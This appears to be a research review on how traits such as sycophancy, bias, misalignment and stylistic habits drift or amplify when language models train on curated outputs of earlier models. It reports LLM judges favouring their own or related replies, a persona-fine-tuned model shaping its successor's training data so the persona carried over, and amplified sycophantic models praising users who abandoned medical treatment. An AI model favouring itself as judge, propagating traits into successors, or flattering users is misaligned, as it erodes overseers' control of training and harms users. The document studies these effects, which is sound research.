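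A five-week project in 2026 tested these equations on small language models. The researcher first fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to seek risk or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest, and the researcher fine-tuned the model on those two. The researcher then measured the trait on prompts not used in training. The judge and the sources of the candidates and alternatives varied across runs.

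The gambling models' trait score was the share of answers in which they chose the risky gamble. The insecure-code models answered three fixed questions about their own coding habits, and the frozen base model scored how insecure the answers were, from 0 to 1.

The project multiplied two quantities, spread and agreement, to forecast how far the kept answers would differ from the whole pool on a trait, as in the Price equation. Spread was the standard deviation of the trait among the six candidates for a prompt. Agreement was the correlation between the judge's preferences and the candidates' trait scores. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in this difference. The product needs no further factor because keeping the top two of six scores from a bell curve raises the average by about one standard deviation.

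The simplest way to predict the successor's trait score is to use the average score of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, this rule's average error was 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Each time, the researcher tested the rule on an experimental condition that had not been used to fit it.

The method was more impressive at forecasting whole runs. Using only the spread, agreement and make-up of the first-round pool, it predicted a run's final score with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Runs moved mostly in the first rounds and then levelled off.

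Adding random error at each step, scaled to the errors in the data, made the simulated runs resemble the real ones. The simulated runs changed direction an average of 1.22 times, compared with 1.20 for the real runs, and their final scores had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370. The bands meant to contain 80% of final scores contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

The researcher also ran one experiment intervening on each predictor. In one run, the pool had lost its variety and the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preferences began to shift the trait again. In another run, the trait had risen nearly to the top of the scale under a base-model judge. The researcher replaced that judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the trait fell.

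The researcher notes that the study tested only two model families, short loops, one kind of training and two traits. Most of the remaining forecast error arose because agreement changed during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the candidates it is given, which training keeps changing. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this was enough to make the trait rise in some and fall in others. The insecure-code scores also rest on the model's descriptions of itself, which are weaker evidence than its code would be. The gambling result is better supported, but choosing a gamble is a single decision, and nobody has shown that the forecast works as well for a diffuse trait such as gloom.

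### Curation as preference training

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop ends. They started from image generators like Midjourney, which offer four pictures for a prompt and let the user enlarge one. The enlarged pictures end up in public datasets used to train later models.

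In their model, a user sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) represents how much users like it. The next model trains only on the picks. Its distribution is the current model's multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward and on the competing samples. The weight is always below K, so if users choose from pairs, no sample's probability can more than double in one round. A rare habit can still spread quickly. If users always pick a reply with the habit when they see one, the share of replies with it rises from 0.1% to 64% after ten rounds of pairs, or after five rounds of choices among four.

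As K grows, the rule approaches

new p(x) ∝ p(x) · e^r(x)

and after t rounds the original probabilities have been multiplied by e^(t·r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the ideal solution of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a high reward while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting version. That solution is p(x) · e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of curation correspond to β = 1/t. After ten rounds the penalty is in effect a tenth as strong as after one, although nobody in the loop has trained a reward model or set a penalty.

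Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance, until it reaches the highest level that the first model could produce. The variance then vanishes, leaving the first model's distribution restricted to its highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions. Suppose a favourite word occurs in 10% of the first model's replies but in 40% of its highest-reward replies. The word ends up in 40% of replies even if users don't care about it.

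The proofs assume a fixed reward with an upper limit and a successor that matches the selected distribution perfectly. Real training meets neither condition exactly. Ferbach and colleagues tested the predictions on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing but airplanes.

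The second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned, with no class named as better. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This is closer to how traits might drift unnoticed. The airplane run shows that selection increases the rewarded trait, and this run shows that it also increases traits correlated with the reward, as the covariance term predicts.

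Mixing in reference data, meaning real data or samples from the first model, limits the change. In the confidence experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced when curated images made up a third of each training set, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the distance from the reference distribution is bounded if the curated share is below 1/K. With choices between pairs (K = 2) and a curated share of one third, no kind of output can become more than twice as common as in the reference data.

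Larger curated shares allow more drift. Suppose a habit appears in 20% of the reference text, and outputs that show it are accepted 1.5 times as often as outputs that don't. If a fifth of each training set is reference text, the habit settles at about 58% instead of taking over. A restart chain behaves the same way when the base model's prior carries a fifth of the weight. If the base model never shows the habit, each restart reduces the habit's rate to 80% of what it was after selection, so the ratio of acceptance rates must exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a rare habit to grow at all. At a ratio of 1.5, the habit settles at 40%. Weak selection can therefore fail to spread a habit in a restart chain even though it would spread the habit if the weights carried over.

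Reference data also offers less protection against people who select outputs in bad faith. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not stop the model from drifting when simulated attackers made the selections.

### When several groups choose

In practice, a developer filters the training text, and users then decide which of the released model's replies to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a loop with two curators, the Owner and the Public. The Owner chooses first, and both make the same kind of reward-weighted choice from a pool.

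The results depend on which outputs the two curators, the Owner (the developer) and the Public (the users), like best. If their favourites are identical, the model ends up producing only those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive, so a trait that only one curator values most highly disappears, even if the other has little against it. If they share no favourites, the Owner's survive, and the Public's preferences determine the final mix among them.

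Falahati and colleagues also prove that, whenever the two curators' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can satisfy three conditions at once. The first is that the loop preserves some of what only the Owner likes best and some of what only the Public likes best. The second is that both curators have equal influence, so swapping their preferences would not change the outcome. The third is that the loop reaches the same result from any starting distribution.

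The theorems assume fixed preferences, perfect learning, and a data pool in which the original text shrinks to a negligible share. The Owner also takes priority partly because the equations set the next model equal to the Owner's selection, while the Public's choices enter only through the data pool. If both filters acted directly on the training text, their acceptance rates would multiply and the order would not matter. For example, suppose the Owner keeps 90% of short replies, 60% of medium ones and 10% of long ones, while the Public keeps 10%, 60% and 90%. The combined rates would be 9%, 36% and 9%, so medium replies would take over after repeated rounds, even though the Owner and the Public each prefer another length.

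Falahati and colleagues demonstrated their results with GPT-2, using preferences about reply length. In each round, the Owner selected 1,000 sentences, the model trained on them and wrote 2,000 replies, and the Public selected 1,000 of these. When both wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferences overlapped, it settled at three to four words. When their preferences did not overlap, it first moved into the Owner's range of three to four words and then rose to about four, the end nearer to the Public's range of five to six.

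This last result fits the theorem, but it also fits a simple compromise between the two ranges. The paper's text and plots also give different target ranges for two of the three cases. The experiment is good evidence that repeated selection can steer a stylistic trait in a language model, but it provides little evidence about which of two curators would prevail in a commercial loop, where replies are hundreds of words long and users disagree with one another.

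Users' preferences may also shift towards what the model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they move part of the way towards the model's average output after every round. If the model becomes more effusive, its users grow fonder of effusive replies and select for them more strongly. Without reference data, the loop can settle on any single output, depending on where it started, but with enough reference data it settles on the same mixture from every starting point.

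Wei and colleagues call the first outcome "winner lock-in" and say that even a slight initial advantage can lead to dominance. However, they prove lock-in only for cases where one output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' preferences are already close to it. They confirmed the general pattern in experiments with image generators and GPT-2, but they simulated the drift in preferences.

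### Who does the selecting

Users are the most varied selectors. Their clicks reflect many tastes, some of which cancel out, and a developer can't inspect the reasons for them. A reward model, trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer, applies one standard to millions of replies, so any error in it skews selection the same way every time. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), such models can favor superficial patterns over qualities that people value, partly because of accidental regularities in their training data. The paper's remedy is to add training pairs that mark the reply with the superficial feature as worse. This changes only the reward model, and someone must identify the feature first.

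An earlier model from the same lineage may also act as the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour related models. Models from four open families made 9,312 pairwise comparisons of replies, and none judged its own. For each family, the study compared how much support its replies received from a judge in the same family and from the other judges, which controls for some families writing better replies. Support from the related judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher, with an average difference of 6.7.

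A preference of that size spreads a habit slowly. If a habit won 56.7% of its comparisons with replies that lacked it, it would take about 17 rounds to spread from 10% of replies to half. Awuni and colleagues also found evidence that the judges may have been responding to familiarity. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a relative's reply as to each token of an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

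The preference can be stronger when a model judges its own replies, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported early on. This bias is easy to mismeasure, because a good model's replies often deserve its highest scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgements, which serve as a proxy for a reply's real quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a different control on current models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same when the judges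 had no grading criteria, and slightly smaller when they could see the models' names. Seeing the names therefore can't be the main cause, and the judges were probably responding to style or content.

The comparison doesn't show which judge was right. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and then reward the recommendation, but the model may be right and the other judges mistaken. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published.

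These experiments compare a model's replies with those of other models, so they don't directly measure an effect that self-preference has in a lineage. When all the candidates come from one model, a bias towards familiar text favours the most typical replies, while a bias towards that model can't affect the choice. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to a reply. Under the large-K rule of Ferbach and colleagues, this reward squares every probability before rescaling, just like sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A 60/40 choice between two phrases becomes 69/31 after one round, 84/16 after two and 96/4 after three.

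If a developer combines replies from the current model with text by people or other models, and the current model does the filtering, its self-preference leads it to discard some of the outside text that would have limited drift. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference itself grows in loops where a model rewards its own replies. This is plausible because each round of training makes the chosen style more probable, and so more familiar to the next model that acts as judge. A fixed outside judge would keep applying its original standard, but it would not rule out other failures. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-training can get worse through its optimisation dynamics alone, even with a well-aligned reward model.

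A model can also shape its successor's training data more directly than by scoring replies. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to have an "awakened" persona helped specify training conversations, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o trained on them adopted the persona.

### Why selection runs out

Selection can change a trait only if the candidates differ in it. If all six candidates are equally flattering, keeping the best two does not change the average flattery, however strongly the judge rewards it. For a yes/no habit with a ratio of 1.5, one round adds 0.05 percentage points if the habit starts at 0.1%, 10 points if it starts at 50%, and 0.3 points if it starts at 99%.

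Selection also uses up the variation in traits that vary by degree. Suppose that warmth follows a bell curve, that a judge keeps the warmest half of the replies, and that the successor fits a new bell curve to those. The average rises by 0.8 standard deviations in the first round, but the standard deviation falls to 60% of its previous value. Each later rise is therefore 60% as large as the one before. The total rise never exceeds about two of the original standard deviations, and more than three quarters of it comes in the first three rounds. The gambling and insecure-code runs, which moved early and then levelled off, are consistent with this.

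How soon this happens in a real lineage depends on how training restores variety. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, selection can only change how often models produce outputs that the first model could already write. But a neural network generalises from its examples, so a successor trained on the warmest replies may write some that are warmer than any of them. New prompts, higher sampling temperatures and text from other sources also add variety. Repeated DPO can push a trait past the level of the chosen examples.

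Developers have good reason to restore variety, because a model that loses it also becomes less capable. *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels* describes models that train on their own most common answer to each maths problem. Their answers become more uniform and their reasoning simpler. The paper proposes a method that still selects the majority answer but gives extra reward to solutions whose reasoning differs from the others. On one competition test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 16.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 4.6% under majority selection alone. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 37.9% at least once, compared with 18.5%.

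For character, the same remedy can restart a drift that had stopped. In the run with the collapsed pool, the trait score had been steady only because the judge had nothing left to choose between, and it moved again as soon as the base model's answers were added. The selector can therefore still have a strong preference when the score has been flat for several generations. To tell whether a score is flat because the candidates no longer differ, a developer has to measure their spread as well as their average.

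## Experiments that restart every generation from the same base model

In a restart chain, only the training text passes from one model to the next, so a chain without a filter tests copying alone. In theory, such a chain pulls every model back towards the base model's habits.

Roe and colleagues ran the main test of this kind on personality-like traits. Their title calls iterative fine-tuning "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Rounding 3.7 gives 4, for example, and rounding again still gives 4. The word fits traits that stay level from one generation to the next or have already faded away, but not traits that are still fading, as they are in many of the generations in their results.

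### Planting seven traits

The seven traits were bliss, superstitious optimism (which the team called "lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Language models wrote the seed replies, many of which were extreme. The hopeless assistant, when asked how to stick to a morning routine, replied that "even a coin flip would be more reliable than me". The sycophantic one praised a user for replacing all their books with rocks. For misalignment, the team used an existing set of replies that recommend reckless investments.

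The team began each chat run by fine-tuning the initial model on the seed replies to make a "seed model". Training for every later generation restarted from the initial model. The initial models were finished chat assistants, mainly Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion.

The same number of seed replies can barely affect one model and saturate another. The team therefore searched, for each model and trait, for the smallest number that raised the seed model's trait score above each of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80. These numbers were sometimes very close together. In one hopelessness case, 14 seed replies took the score past 5, 16 past 40, and 18 past 80.

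GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers to the 12 test questions for each trait. The team averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge assigned a probability of 0.4 to a score of 75, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 70, the answer scored about 75.6. This makes the scores steadier, but it can't correct systematic errors in the judge's scores for a trait. For the Nvidia trait, the team tested for general caution because they thought an opinion about one company was too narrow to survive many generations.

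### Decay and maintenance as the rule

In most chat runs, the planted trait either faded towards the initial model's level or stayed roughly where the seed model had it. Passing on more replies per generation preserved traits better. With 250 or 1,000 replies per generation, the bliss score of Qwen3-4B stayed roughly level, and with enough seed replies the trait lasted for at least 20 generations. More data did not make traits grow more often.

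The exceptions came from small batches. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B when the team used 24 seed replies and passed on 30 or 40 replies per generation, but with 26 seed replies the score fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Hopelessness was just as erratic. The initial Qwen model scored about 2. Some lineages climbed to between 83 and 99, while others with slightly more or fewer seed replies fell back to the initial model's level.

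Chance could explain some of this growth. Suppose a trait is either present or absent in each reply, half of the seed model's replies show it, and every successor copies the observed share exactly. With batches of 30, the share would rise by at least 15 points by the fourth generation in about a fifth of chains, and a rise that large counts as amplification. With batches of 1,000, this would practically never happen. Real traits vary by degree, so they probably move less by chance than in this example, but the contrast between small and large batches matches what Roe and colleagues found.

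The researchers also tested whether traits could grow through the kind of text that developers collect from the web. The models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next generation trained on those documents. The team used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested only three traits (bliss, misalignment and the Nvidia view) because the others were hard to define for documents.

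Only 12 of the 270 document runs met the definition of amplification: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia view and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each generation passed on 30 documents and held steady or faded when it passed on 50. Because the definition uses the highest score from any generation after the third, a single noisy measurement can qualify a run, so some of the 12 may be false positives. However, in a few cases the trait grew again when the team changed the learning rate or the number of examples per training step, although most such changes led to decay.

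The bliss trait grew in no more document runs than caution about a share did, though one of the bliss documents looks alarming out of context. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters ended it with the line "When another AI speaks these words, the spiral grows," following a request that readers pass the text on.

### Repeating the runs that grew

To test whether the growth was repeatable, Roe and colleagues reran some of the chat settings with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance choices in sampling and training. Some reruns kept the original seed model and repeated only the later generations, while others retrained the seed model too. With the original seed model, the lucky trait grew in none of ten reruns of one setting, whereas sycophancy grew in five of ten. Neither trait grew in the reruns with retrained seed models.

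The table gives the results of all their restart replications.

| Trait | Reruns that amplified with the original seed model | Reruns that amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia view | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 27 of 140 | 1 of 140 |

The difference between 24 and 26 lucky seed replies was therefore probably not a real threshold. If 24 had been special, some of the reruns should have shown growth too. The sycophancy figure is also less general than it looks, since all five successes came from one of the four settings.

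Retraining the seed models on only 16 or so replies often failed to give them the trait. The retrained hopelessness runs began near the initial model's low score and stayed there, so they had no trait to amplify. These runs are therefore little evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

The reruns with the original seed model are a better guide to that question. They overstate how often traits grow in general, because the team chose settings in which growth had already appeared. But hopelessness grew again in two thirds of its reruns, too often for luck in the later generations to explain. Seed models trained by the same recipe apparently differ in whether a trait tends to grow from the text they write.

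### Stronger traits and worse text

When a trait grew in the chat and document runs, the text usually got worse. In one lineage, the judge's score for luckiness rose almost to the maximum, but by then the replies were mostly repeated good-luck emojis. When misalignment grew, the text became short, repetitive insults. In the hopelessness runs, Llama wrote strings of apologies, and Qwen repeated single tokens or copied the user's question. A trait score near 100 in such a run reflects the model's breakdown as much as its hopelessness.

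Besides the judge's coherence score, Roe and colleagues measured the damage using the share of characters that were emojis, the average sentence length, and a modified version of perplexity. Ordinary perplexity can make broken text look good when it repeats itself, because a model can easily predict repetition. The modified version scores short blocks of text without the preceding context, so repetition improves the score less.

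They call this collapse a partial shield against amplification, because a developer would notice a model that answers in emojis and would not release it, which would stop the trait from spreading. The argument is reasonable for the traits that ended in collapse, but it rests largely on five selected cases, and sycophancy is a serious exception. The amplified sycophantic models repeated a few templates of praise but otherwise stayed fluent. When users said they had stopped taking medication or would try essential oils instead of surgery, the models called this brave or inspiring and never advised against it. The trade-off was also weaker when DPO continued from the previous generation's weights.

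This protection also doesn't cover a trait that persists without growing. If a seed model gives bad advice fluently and its successors do the same for 20 generations, users can be harmed even if the trait never gets stronger. The evidence also doesn't rule out a rise of ten points, which would not count as amplification and might leave the text intact.

### Limits of the chat and document runs

The team chose extreme seed examples and fully synthetic training sets because milder conditions had not produced growth. Planted traits rarely grew even under these conditions, which makes the evidence that their amplification is rare more convincing. A commercial training set would also contain human text, which should weaken a planted trait further. The prompts were open-ended requests for advice, which the team thought made growth more likely because they left room for many traits to show.

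Other simplifications make the results less reassuring. The chat and document runs had no filter, and strong enough selection can make a trait grow even in a restart chain. Training and testing also used single questions, so the experiments would have missed a trait that appears only after a long conversation.

The experiments were also small, with at most 1,000 replies per batch and models from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Roe and colleagues found that using 10 or 100 times as many examples had little further effect, but they warn that this may not hold for the enormous datasets used in pretraining. Because they tested each trait with 12 questions, their scores are better suited to comparing generations of one lineage than to comparing traits.

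The most important limitation may be that the traits were added for the experiment. A drastic personality that a model learned from a few dozen examples is a poor proxy for a mild leaning it already had. In other experiments, such leanings grew.

### Leanings that the model already had

The main earlier example is Holistic AI's experiment with GPT-2, first posted in 2024 and published in a conference volume in December 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles about US politics, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The fine-tuned model then wrote a synthetic version of each article in 64-token blocks, much as in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. The next model trained on these synthetic articles, and the process ran for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right.

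Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning, 47.9% were centrist, and about 5% were left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off.

Several differences could explain why this slant grew when most of the traits planted by Roe and colleagues did not. GPT-2 already favoured right-leaning text, so the pull towards the prior was at first in the same direction as the drift. The researchers also generated text without random sampling. If they always took the most likely token, this was the most extreme form of sharpening and could have pushed the slant past GPT-2's original level.

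It is also unclear whether this was a restart experiment. Each model trained on its predecessor's articles, but the description of the procedure doesn't specify whether training started from the original GPT-2 or from the predecessor's weights. The classifier may also be less reliable on late generations. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall when tested on human-written articles, but late generations of GPT-2 wrote repetitive text unlike anything in that test.

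The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The share of right-leaning articles rose by 13.9 percentage points from the first fine-tuned model to the peak. Roe and colleagues would not have counted this rise as amplification if they had applied their 15-point rule to it. The comparison is rough, because a share of articles and a judge's score are different scales, but it shows how much a finding of amplification depends on the threshold.

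Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied another existing leaning, the association between gender and occupation. They used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. In each generation, the model either completed biographies from their first 30 tokens or wrote new ones after reading three real examples. The team ran both restart and carry-over chains. To measure bias, they gave each model biographies it had not seen, asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women.

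They report that the bias grew in both kinds of chain before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. If so, the loss of coherence would come too late to offer much protection against this kind of drift. But the evidence for the timing is mixed. In the carry-over chains, the team computed perplexity on the text that each model had just trained on, so an improvement may only mean that the text had become more predictable. In the carry-over chain with three example biographies, the bias score rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two generations but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. Over the same period, the model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. In the chain that completed existing biographies, the bias score ended higher, at 19.4.

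### One pull, three outcomes

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* that political leanings sometimes grew, sometimes shrank and sometimes changed sides over chains of 20 generations. Every generation started from a fresh base model, drawn at random from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The first model trained on 8,000 human texts. Each later model trained on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, to which the team added the latest model's output and newly sampled human text.

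For the political test, the human text was tweets by US senators. The team prepared five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had a larger language model rate the lean of the generated tweets. When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the generated tweets became more moderate over the generations. A slight left lean grew, and a slight right lean reversed.

A single cause could produce all three outcomes. Suppose that the models' own tendency lies slightly to the left, at −2 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and that each chain starts at the human average and moves a third of the way towards that point. A chain that starts at +9 ends at about +5.3, and one that starts at −9 ends at about −6.7, so both become more moderate. A chain that starts at −1 ends at about −1.3, which looks like amplification, and one that starts at +0.5 ends at about −0.3,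 which looks like a reversal. Kovač and colleagues did not fit this model to their data, but it reproduces their pattern and agrees with the theory of convergence to a prior. Reported "bias amplification" may therefore depend more on the starting point than on the loop.

The models kept writing about politics, but the share of neutral tweets rose and the shares of extreme tweets on both sides fell. Mildly partisan tweets stayed about as common as before.

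The same account could explain why existing leanings grow and planted traits fade. Hopelessness fits less well, because the initial models scored only about 2 to 5 on it, yet it grew in most of the reruns that kept the original seed model. These lineages ended in repetition, so hopelessness may have grown because short, repetitive text is especially easy for the next model to copy from a small batch, rather than because of a hidden preference for gloom. The most direct test would be to follow a planted trait and an existing leaning through the same chain, which none of these teams did.

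### How the human text changes the drift

In the chains that Kovač and colleagues ran, human text in the pool limited the change, but the amount needed varied with the kind of text. With one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when a sixteenth of the newly added text was model-generated. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off. The pattern differed for Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. On Wikipedia, the losses were largest at intermediate shares, which the team tentatively attributed to an interaction between the models' tendencies and the human text.

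The researchers divided four datasets of human text into 800 clusters of similar texts, ran two chains on each, and looked for properties of a cluster that predicted how much quality and variety its chains lost. Clusters with a varied vocabulary lost more of both, while clusters of well-written text lost less. Clusters with a wider range of meanings also lost less quality. These are correlations, and texts with a varied vocabulary may differ from others in ways the team did not measure.

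In another experiment, each model learned from a mix of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, then generated all three. The changes in each kind of text depended mostly on the human examples of that kind. Of 21 statistically significant relationships, only three were between the human examples of one kind and the changes in another.

If character behaves in the same way, a model could become more effusive in casual conversation while its encyclopedic prose stayed the same, and a test on one type of prompt might not reveal the change. But Kovač and colleagues measured quality and variety, not character. Narrow training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions, so some traits may spread beyond the kind of text where they began.

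### Grammar and rare turns of phrase

Guo and colleagues show that prose style may change over generations even when nobody has deliberately trained a trait into the model. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions over ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, restarting each generation from the same base model. The text kept only 32% of its original entropy (a measure of how evenly it uses the available options) for the rarest quarter of these constructions, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

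The first constructions to disappear were those that depend on context, including rhetorical questions, clefts ("It was Ann who called") and left-dislocations ("That film, I loved it"). They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Writers use such constructions for emphasis and to address the reader, so losing them would make a model sound plainer and more uniform, even if every sentence remained correct.

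The models also regularised their grammar. The share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while the common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish.

The team used three filters to separate the effect of selection from the effect of having less text. The first kept all the passages, the second kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that a larger model rated best. The model rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. The team compared the filters by their effect on compositionality, which is how closely similarity in meaning matches similarity in grammar.

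Compositionality began at 0.41. After ten generations it fell to 0.31 without a filter and 0.33 with the random filter, so discarding text at random made almost no difference. With the quality filter it rose to 0.48. A second judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result, which makes it less likely that the first judge was favouring text like its own.

With the quality filter, compositionality reached 0.51 in the fifth generation, above the average of 0.43 in three collections of human writing. Verbs also became more regular than in the seed text, though much less so than without the filter. Filtering for clear communication can therefore prevent one kind of decline while making the prose less like human writing in another respect.

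Lower sampling temperatures and smaller batches sped up these changes. The temporary rise in compositionality peaked in the fourth generation at a temperature of 1.0, in the third at 0.8 and in the second at 0.5. Cutting the batch from 50,000 passages to 5,000 moved the peak to the first or second generation.

The results are unusually clean. All five of the team's predictions held in both models, and the main effects were about two to four standard deviations, with only five runs per condition. Large batches and identical starting weights should reduce variation between runs, which would inflate effects measured in standard deviations, but other researchers still need to repeat the experiment.

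One of the five confirmations is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency drops from common to rare words, as a sign of narrowing vocabulary. But for a fixed set of words, a lower exponent means the text uses them more evenly. The early loss of rare constructions is better supported than the exact figures, because finite samples and low sampling temperatures would both produce it.

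## Experiments in which each generation keeps its predecessor's weights

When each generation keeps its predecessor's weights, training begins where the last round stopped, so small changes to the weights can add up. Two studies from 2026 found steep drift in models trained this way. The drift came from pairs of preferred and rejected replies in one study, and from a short phrase that the model saw only in its role as teacher in the other.

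### Preferring the newest model

Roe and colleagues used DPO to simulate a developer whose users always prefer the latest model. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs, with chosen replies from a trait's seed set and rejected replies from the initial model. In each later round, the newest model and the initial model replied to the same 40 to 160 prompts, and the newest model's reply was always the chosen one. Training then continued from the newest model's weights.

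The trait can grow even though no judge selected replies for it, because the chosen and rejected replies come from different models. The chosen replies come from the model in training, so by the zero-gradient identity their gradients average to zero in the first step of each round. The rejected replies come from the initial model, so their gradients don't cancel, and on average the first step moves the model in training away from the initial model.

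For a single habit, this average push is proportional to the habit's share of the chosen replies minus its share of the rejected ones. A habit that appears in 3% of the newest model's replies and 2% of the initial model's becomes more common, which widens the gap for the next round. A habit that is already rarer than it was at the start becomes rarer still. The method therefore magnifies any difference between the two models, whether or not anyone introduced it deliberately.

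DPO's β setting, which limits how far training moves a model from a reference model, did not prevent this drift. Roe and colleagues reset the reference to the newest model at the start of every round, so β limited the change in each round but not the total change across rounds.

### Why a restart changes the outcome

The starting weights can determine whether a difference between models grows or shrinks. Suppose the newest model differs from the initial model by D in a habit's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds), and one round of training changes the log-odds by g times D. If training starts from the newest model's weights, the difference becomes (1 + g)D, which grows for any g above zero. If training restarts from the initial model's weights, the difference becomes gD, which grows only if g is above 1.

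Suppose g is 0.5 and the habit appears in 2% of the initial model's replies and 3% of the seeded model's. With carry-over, it rises to about 8% after three rounds and 32% after five. With restarts, it falls to 2.1% after three.

The value of g depends on how long the training runs. With unlimited pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when

new p(x) ∝ r(x) · ( newest p(x) / initial p(x) )^(1/β)

where r is the reference model. At that point g equals 1/β, which lies between 2.5 and 40 for the settings that Roe and colleagues tried. A restart chain would then amplify traits as well. Their training stopped far short of this optimum, since each model saw at most 160 pairs in most runs, and saw each pair once. On this account, restarts protect a lineage only if each round of preference training is light.

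### Growth across traits and settings

Roe and colleagues tested four traits in this arm. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The lucky trait grew in every run of the main experiment that used 80 or more pairs per round. Some of the bliss and lucky runs ended at an extreme level of the trait. Batch size, learning rate and β affected how far the scores rose, but they rose over a wide range of these settings. In the SFT runs, by contrast, growth was erratic.

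The scores in the first rounds were close to the initial model's. The seed training had evidently changed the model too little for the judge to detect on 12 questions, and later rounds magnified that change. A flat score over the first few generations is therefore weak evidence that a lineage is stable.

Traits also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two generations back instead of the initial model. This setup is more realistic, because a developer is more likely to compare a new model with a recent one than with a distant ancestor. In the algebra above, using a recent model as the comparison makes each round's change g times the previous round's, so the trait soon levels off if g is well below 1. A value of g near 1 would fit both this result and the flat restart runs, but nobody has measured g.

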